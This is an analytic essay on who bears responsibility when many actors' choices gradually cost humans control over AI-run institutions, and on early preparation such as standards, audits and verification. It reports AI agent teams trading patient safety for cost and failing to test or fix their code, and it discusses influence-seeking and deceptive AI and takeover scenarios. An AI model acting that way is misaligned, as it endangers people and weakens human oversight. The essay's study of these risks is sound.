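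If 500 offices automate, there is a 1 in 400 chance that the threshold was exactly 500, in which case any one of them could have prevented the loss by not automating. The expected harm from each office's decision is therefore £125 million, far more than the office saves. But if all 1,000 automate, they pass the threshold by at least 300. Each office can then truthfully say that the loss would have happened without it, although together they have saved £10 billion and lost £50 billion.

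Kagan accepts this kind of exception. If a customer somehow knows that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, the 67th purchase can't trigger an order, and Kagan sees no objection to it based on its effect on chickens. Most of the gradual stories resemble the case where all 1,000 offices automate, because competition pushes nearly everyone the same way. On Kagan's argument, people therefore have strong reasons to hold back while the result is still uncertain, but very weak ones once they expect everyone else to give in.

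Real thresholds may also be further away than an average suggests. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against relying on expected consequences in such cases. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes one of his reasons, that supply chains hold spare stock as a buffer. Someone who knew about this stock might be confident that one purchase was far from the threshold for changing an order.

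### Is there always a threshold?

Nefsky's main objection to Kagan is that there may be no exact threshold to cross. A lake can have too few fish to recover even though no single fish's removal made the difference. Nefsky also imagines someone raising a voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time, measured by a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. When the reading changes, it probably changes at that instant because of some flicker in the machine rather than the last tiny increase.

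The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan by arguing that only the word "healthy" is vague, and that each fish taken (or every few) makes the population's prospects slightly worse. In the meter case, if we hold the flicker fixed, there must be some lowest voltage at which the reading would have changed, so one of the increases mattered, even if it wasn't the last.

This seems right about fish, but it is less clear that it works for human control. A reader commenting on the post points out that when two people share millions of gallons of water, one extra drop for either of them isn't unfair at all, because only rough equality matters. Human control may be similar. If people need only roughly enough say over their institutions, one official more or fewer may not change whether they have it.

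Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an individual act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as the act isn't superfluous. Roughly, an act can help if the result is still possible but might fail because too few people act that way. In another of Parfit's examples, 10,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. One pint gives each man only an extra drop. It still helps while the cart might end up with too little water, but adds nothing once the cart is overflowing.

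### An engineer, an investor, a voter and a minister

On Kagan's view, an engineer in a story of gradual loss of control has little reason to refuse to write code that a colleague would write next week anyway. On Nefsky's view, she has a reason if enough engineers might still refuse, so it matters a great deal whether anyone is organising them.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz would hold her accountable either way, because she intends to do her part in the company's project. But Nefsky points out that accountability in Kutz's sense doesn't require wrongdoing. If a friend spreads our picnic blanket over a gardener's flowers while I fetch the drinks, I may owe the gardener an apology even though I did nothing wrong.

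When a small investor sells her shares, the main effect is that someone else owns them. Her vote at the annual meeting probably matters more, especially if large funds are undecided.

A voter has a tiny chance of deciding an election, but the stakes can make up for that. If a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a result worth £100 to each of 60 million people, the expected benefit of voting is £600. The chance is far smaller in a landslide, and the benefit disappears if Duvenaud is right that every party would face the same pressures in office.

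The minister doesn't face this puzzle if she can make a rule for all 1,000 offices. Her decision then changes the outcome by itself, so she can't use the excuses of people who each control one office.

### Who must act, and what they must do

When many people contributed to a harm, one option is to hold the whole organisation responsible. A company can compensate people and change its procedures, which no single employee could do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* cites Meir Dan-Cohen's argument that we misunderstand large organisations when we overlook what distinguishes them from their members. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* raises the worry that blaming a group is unjust to members who didn't cause the harm. Thompson adds that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally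 guilty or all excused, however much each did.

Penalties are also harder to use in the gradual stories. A court can fine the insurance company, but it can't fine the production web, which is a pattern of trade among many companies and has no board or bank account of its own. Penalties that come after the harm are also of little use if nobody can undo it.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed a forward-looking answer in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when the building's owner decides to redevelop it. She can't find anything affordable near her job, spends her savings on a car so she can live further away, and then can't pay the deposit of three months' rent that a new landlord wants. Everyone she deals with obeys the law, and some are kind, but she may still end up homeless.

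Young thinks that everyone whose actions help to keep such a housing market going shares a responsibility to change it, and that looking for a culprit would be a mistake. People can meet this responsibility only by organising with others. How much a person should do depends on her power over the process, how much she benefits from it, her interest in changing it, and whether she belongs to a group that can already act together. Victims share the responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in change.

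This fits the insurance case well. The insurers have most of the power, and their trade association gives them a ready way to act. Customers have less power but a strong interest. Young's account is less definite about what anyone must do in the near term. In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects to separating responsibility from blame so sharply. She argues that someone who has a duty to help change things and does nothing for years must eventually deserve blame.

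Thompson's more specific solution is to appoint particular people in advance to watch how an organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, when its structure makes failure likely. He admits it is ironic to add people when the problem is that too many are already involved. But if the organisation then fails because of many other people's combined mistakes, everyone still knows who should have been watching for it.

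Thompson's example of what goes wrong without this is the official commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its 567-page report deliberately blamed no individual. The commission complained that "information was not shared" but didn't name the people who had failed to share it, so a reformer couldn't tell which jobs to redesign. One of the chairmen said later that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had more independent experts and traced the blowout to specific mistakes.

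For the insurer, Thompson's approach might mean appointing an appeals officer who could reverse any decision and would have to report each year whether her staff could still do the work unaided. Of the three answers, only this one specifies what a particular person should do before the harm occurs. But someone has to create the post, and no one has the authority to appoint such an officer for the world economy.

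### A safety lead in a team of AI agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested something close to Thompson's idea on AI agents. They compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and usually ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient away cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would have been $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't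 meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

Teams sacrificed more patients than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

The researchers then tried different ways of assigning responsibility. In one, the manager named a coder as safety lead, with the job of making the whole system safe and permission to change anyone's code. The table shows the gain over an ordinary team, averaged across the five models.

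| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points |
| Written safety document | 15 points |
| Single agent | 24 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points |

Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to take their concerns to the manager or having agents review one another's work.

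One possible reason, based on the agents' records, is that agents in the Mythos Preview teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer of its failures. They were also less likely to fix the failures they found. Across all five models, these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The researchers observed the behaviours but didn't control them, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

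The results of the second task give less support to naming a lead. Agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. A safety lead alone improved the safety score by only 1.5 points, while a lead and a document together improved it by 8.5, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. Failing to test and fix the program explained much less of the gap here.

People behave somewhat like these teams. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

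Naming a safety lead might not work as well in a company. The lead in the experiment could rewrite any part of the program, and no one could dismiss it or cut its budget. Its teammates had no careers to protect. Catching more sepsis cases made the program more expensive to use, but the team had no competitor that would take its customers. A safety officer at the insurance company would face all the pressures missing from the experiment. The experiment is better evidence about what to avoid. A company that tells all its staff that safety is everyone's job may be relying on the kind of instruction that failed.

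### Does a story without a culprit excuse the powerful?

Critch and Russell sort large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They first ask whether a unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, they classify the harm as diffusion of responsibility. If so, they ask what the group's members expected and intended, which separates honest mistakes from "willful indifference" and deliberate attacks.

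One of their stories shows why the first category is useful. Scientists release a program that predicts things about people from public information. Employers use it to avoid hiring anyone likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some start to steal. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the predictions come true. An investigator who looked only for a villain would miss the loop between the employers and the police.

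But because of the order of the questions, a harm that many companies create together goes into the first category even if the heads of the three largest knew exactly what they were doing. "No one was primarily responsible" can then easily turn into "everyone was equally responsible". Rich's critics similarly complained that *Losing Earth* blamed human nature for a failure that oil companies had worked to bring about.

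People in the gradual stories differ greatly in power. The few dozen who, by Davidson's guess, control AI development know more than a customer or a junior engineer does, and several have publicly warned of the danger, so they can hardly claim they didn't know about it. Their best excuse is competition, which is fair for a company that can't stop alone but much weaker for one that also opposes rules that would let everyone stop together. Karnofsky's A won't even lobby for a law that would bind rivals, and so helps maintain the competitive pressure that A offers as an excuse.

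If Kulveit is right that presidents and chief executives mostly serve their institutions, they deserve less blame for what those institutions do, but they still have more options than anyone else in the story. A chief executive who can't afford to stop alone can say publicly which rule would allow her to stop, and can use the money her company now spends lobbying against that rule to support it.

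## Preparation as the place where choice remains

In the gradual accounts, people have few good options in the middle of a crisis, so the remedies lie in upstream preparation. This is the research, rules, institutions and security measures that people put in place beforehand and that determine what anyone can do during the crisis. For example, a chief executive can support a rule that binds her rivals this year, while everyone could still tolerate it, but enforcing the same rule might mean civil war once a production web feeds the population.

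### Giving B something cheaper to ask for

*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* ends with four remedies, and each weakens one of A's reasons for refusing B.

The first is alignment research, which would let B ask for modest changes to training instead of a halt. Karnofsky hopes for progress in reading AI systems' internal workings, in limiting what they know or how far ahead they plan, and in using them to check one another.

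Standards that bind every company would answer A's point that somebody less cautious will go ahead. Karnofsky compares them to the Clean Air Act. A carmaker won't delay a new model by itself to reduce pollution, but if the law requires every carmaker to reduce pollution, doing so becomes part of running a profitable business. He imagines companies making voluntary commitments first, new companies feeling pressure to match them, and governments later turning them into laws and treaties. Companies can drop voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did with its commitment to stop unilaterally.

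Standards could also settle what counts as evidence. Karnofsky suggests that companies agree in advance that some kinds of evidence aren't enough to show a system is safe. Suppose A's company had agreed two years earlier, when nobody had a chart to defend, that a chart showing fewer incidents wasn't enough. A would then have needed stronger evidence before selling the bigger model, and the company would no longer have carried on by default.

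With stronger security, a company could slow down without giving foreign spies more time to steal its work. The last remedy is a careful company that is months ahead of its competitors. It could put its money, best staff and AI systems into safety research and publish the results, or offer rivals a share of its profits in return for some control over what they release. Karnofsky admits that a company this careful may struggle to stay ahead.

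### Keeping people able to take over

Christiano's remedy is an expensive effort to rely less on fragile machines. It would give the general in *What failure looks like* some human crews to turn to when the machines do not carry out her order.

Christiano also thinks it may help to avoid training a whole system only on its final result. A company could train one part to forecast demand and another to place orders, so that its staff understand what each part does. He expects this to make influence-seeking less likely to appear, but to help little once that behavior has spread through many systems.

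Kulveit and colleagues sort their remedies into four groups.

| Group | Example | Later choice it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring human influence | Track the share of major company decisions that AI makes | Legislators can act on an agreed figure before the harm is obvious |
| Limiting AI influence | Require human oversight of critical decisions, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human work | A ministry that wants to take work back still has people who can do it |
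| Strengthening human influence | Require laws that people can understand without help | Voters can tell what their government has done and object to it |
| Aligning whole systems | Study how companies, states and AI systems could serve people together | Reformers know what they are aiming for |

They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries without the limit may become the richest. A stopgap can still be valuable if people use the time to build something that lasts.

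Strengthening human influence is not straightforward. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would necessarily serve citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more vulnerable if AI had already distorted the culture. The last group is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a compelling picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep real influence, so a government could fund the research now but would have no plan to adopt.

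### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a general difficulty with acting early. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

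Of the four tests, a regulator who acts early passes on cost and fails on knowledge, and one who acts late does the reverse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds the "pacing problem", in which legal institutions change more slowly than the technology they regulate. A government that waits for good evidence may therefore also end up with rules written for outdated models.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and he favoured rules that people could adapt to new evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keeping regulation flexible, and studying possible futures early, including which rules people living in them would accept.

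Flexibility can be worth paying for. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that it will lose control of its offices if it automates them.

| Policy | Cost now | Cost later, if the danger is real | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit automation now | £10 billion | None | £10 billion |
| Automate, and reverse it if necessary | None | £100 billion | £20 billion |
| Automate, but keep trained staff and a second supplier | £2 billion | £20 billion | £6 billion |

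The government can choose the third policy without knowing whether the danger is real. If reversing the automation cost only £25 billion, however, waiting would be the best choice, with an expected cost of £5 billion. The case for preparation therefore depends on how quickly the cost of a late correction rises. That cost rose steadily with climate change, but in stories of gradual loss of control it may rise beyond what anyone can pay.

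*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when harms spread through connected systems, as a flaw in a widely used stock-trading tool could, regulators may have to step in before the harm has fully appeared. It adds that the case for strong intervention may weaken over time. This reverses the usual advice to start gently and tighten the rules as evidence arrives.

### Does this only move the problem?

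If competition and doubt stop A from pausing, they might also stop A from preparing. After all, A refuses even a larger safety budget.

Preparation is also weaker than a halt in one way, because somebody has to use it later. If governments have a 50% chance of building a reliable way to shut down a network of automated companies, and a later government has a 30% chance of using it in time, the chance of success is 15%.

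Still, the earlier choice usually costs less and requires less certainty. A safety budget, for example, costs less than a halt. A school holds fire drills without any evidence of an imminent fire, but it would want some evidence before closing for a year.

In one arms control case, preparation created an option. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Experts developed a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors have no comparable test for a dangerous AI system. Without one, two leaders who both want a deal may be unable to make it. They can pay for research on such a test without trusting each other.

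The objection applies to only some kinds of preparation. International limits on AI in the economy face nearly the same competitive pressure as a halt. Funding a detector or training a few hundred inspectors doesn't, and a single government can do either.

### Ordinary votes and signatures

Much early preparation consists of votes and orders, which stories of gradual loss of control lack. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people used them. In September 2025, he signed a milder law, SB 53.

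The veto does well on three of the four tests. Newsom had the authority, he had heard both sides in detail, and he could have survived the industry's anger. The effect of signing is harder to judge, because an audit helps only if somebody acts on what it finds. But the delay is easy to measure. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, and according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), those audits start in 2028.

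Such state laws remained possible because the US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a provision from a budget bill that was meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

By December 2026, the main measures were these:

| Measure | Main requirements | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
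| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | In force at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers | Powers since August 2, 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | December 31, 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 |

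The penalties differ widely. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The White House accord is voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to its deadlines.

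These measures would help B. A published framework gives B a written standard to hold A to, and whistleblower protection makes it safer to tell outsiders when the company ignores that standard. None of them caps how capable a model may be, though OpenAI has since proposed such a cap.

They do much less about a diffuse loss of influence. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The insurance company in the previous section had no incident to report when it dismissed its last human assessor. The production web could also grow for years without such an incident, with every company in it obeying the law.

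Nobody has to measure how much human judgment remains across a country's banks, courts and ministries. The EU's AI law comes closest to requiring this. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", and separate rules require people to be able to oversee AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and the courts. But the Commission's new powers apply to companies that provide models, and the oversight rules apply to one system at a time. A legislature could order a country-wide count now, using the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, and it would cost far less than a limit on AI.

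### How much time is left

In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the estimate, using internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration in the next year.

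The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply well to messier work.

The difference is large for a legislature that takes two years to pass a law and begin enforcing it. In that time, AI will make about four years' worth of progress at the old rate if the pace has doubled, and just under three years' worth if the pace is actually 1.4 times as fast.

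Based on METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) now think it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If they are right, the first audits in Illinois will examine companies where AI already runs the research.

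Even so, AI that is better than humans at research would not immediately make people powerless. Banks, courts and armies would first have to hand their work over to AI, and some would take years to do so. There may therefore be much less time for alignment research than for protecting human roles in institutions, though very capable AI could also persuade institutions to automate faster.

A warning threshold that a company sets in advance can also be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.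 Preparation helped here by giving outsiders a threshold to argue about, but people still had to decide whether the evidence met it, and some of them had reasons to prefer one answer.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that "we are running out of time", but adds that governments could stop the companies, the companies could stop themselves, or the estimates could be wrong.

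### A scenario built from early decisions

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, recommends what governments should do, whereas the group's *AI 2027* was a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need to make their systems safe, without worrying that the other will cut corners.

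Under the first steps in the plan's *Executive summary*, each country declares its computing power, and the world pauses all new training runs while negotiators work out the rules for resuming. The plan rejects a permanent pause on the grounds that it would probably collapse within years or decades and would give a secret project more time to succeed.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the countries would check on each other. They would move their AI chips to data centres that inspectors can visit, and account for at least 98.5% of the chips. If there were 20 million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000, enough to fill a very large data centre, so the plan reduces cheating without ruling it out. It also places each side's newest computers where the other can reach them, so a country that broke the deal could lose the machines it needed to benefit from doing so.

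The story has a decision point as clear as the vote in *AI 2027*. In an interview with Kokotajlo summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), a president has to choose in 2028 or 2029. But the technology for verifying the deal is one to two years away, according to Astral Codex Ten. For a president to have it in 2028, somebody must pay for the work in 2026 or 2027. Without it, a president could want a deal that neither country was able to check.

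*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the plan treats the United States as a single actor. Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, states influence where companies build, and a formal treaty needs the Senate. A reader of the announcement raises the possibility that an alarmed government would take over the AI companies. Both criticisms seem fair, and they suggest that more preparation is needed. Congress could decide in advance what a president may order in an emergency and who can review the order, so that officials don't have to improvise as they did with the export controls in June.

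Plan A also leaves much of the problem in *Gradual Disempowerment* unsolved. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and people share in the new wealth through a Citizen's Dividend. They are far richer, but the state no longer needs most of them as workers. The delay would give people a decade to find another way to keep their influence, and they would have to start while they still had it.

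### Surviving without much preparation

Karnofsky doesn't think people are doomed if they prepare badly. In early 2023 he argued for what he calls "success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the groups working on the problem of misaligned AI barely grew and made no surprising discoveries.

Karnofsky first argues that aligning AI systems at roughly human level might turn out to be easy. Training might teach them to do what their supervisors hope for, particularly if companies take basic precautions, such as rewarding other AI systems for finding flaws in the ones being trained. Safe systems could then outnumber dangerous ones and do much of the remaining work, including safety research and finding security holes. Karnofsky thinks most successful human projects look messy from close up, as when a bed net full of holes still prevents malaria.

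Some of his reasons are weaker now. He was reassured that the most capable models of the time were trained with very little reinforcement learning, which can reward deception, though he guessed that this might change. Reinforcement learning has since become a major part of training. His argument also concerns takeover by misaligned systems, so it is less reassuring about obedient AI that makes people unnecessary.

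Karnofsky sees reason to prepare even if luck plays a part. If the outcome could go either way, a modest improvement in security or research may make the difference. Someone who believed that only a perfect plan could work would have less reason to prepare.

### Preparing for the wrong future

The other risk is acting early on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed, but less than three months later they brought them sharply forward. Even their most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's report.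 Forecasters are right to change their minds when the evidence changes, but a government can't rebuild its policy every three months.

A long pause that proved unnecessary would delay useful medicines and cost companies a lot of money. It could also strengthen the officials who enforced it and make the public less willing to believe the next warning. Expiry dates like those on the school bans reduce some of these harms, because officials have to defend the measure again to extend it.

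Other measures depend much less on the forecast. The insurers' shared appeals panel would cost the same whether a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027 or 2047, and in the meantime it would get some customers' wrongly refused claims paid.
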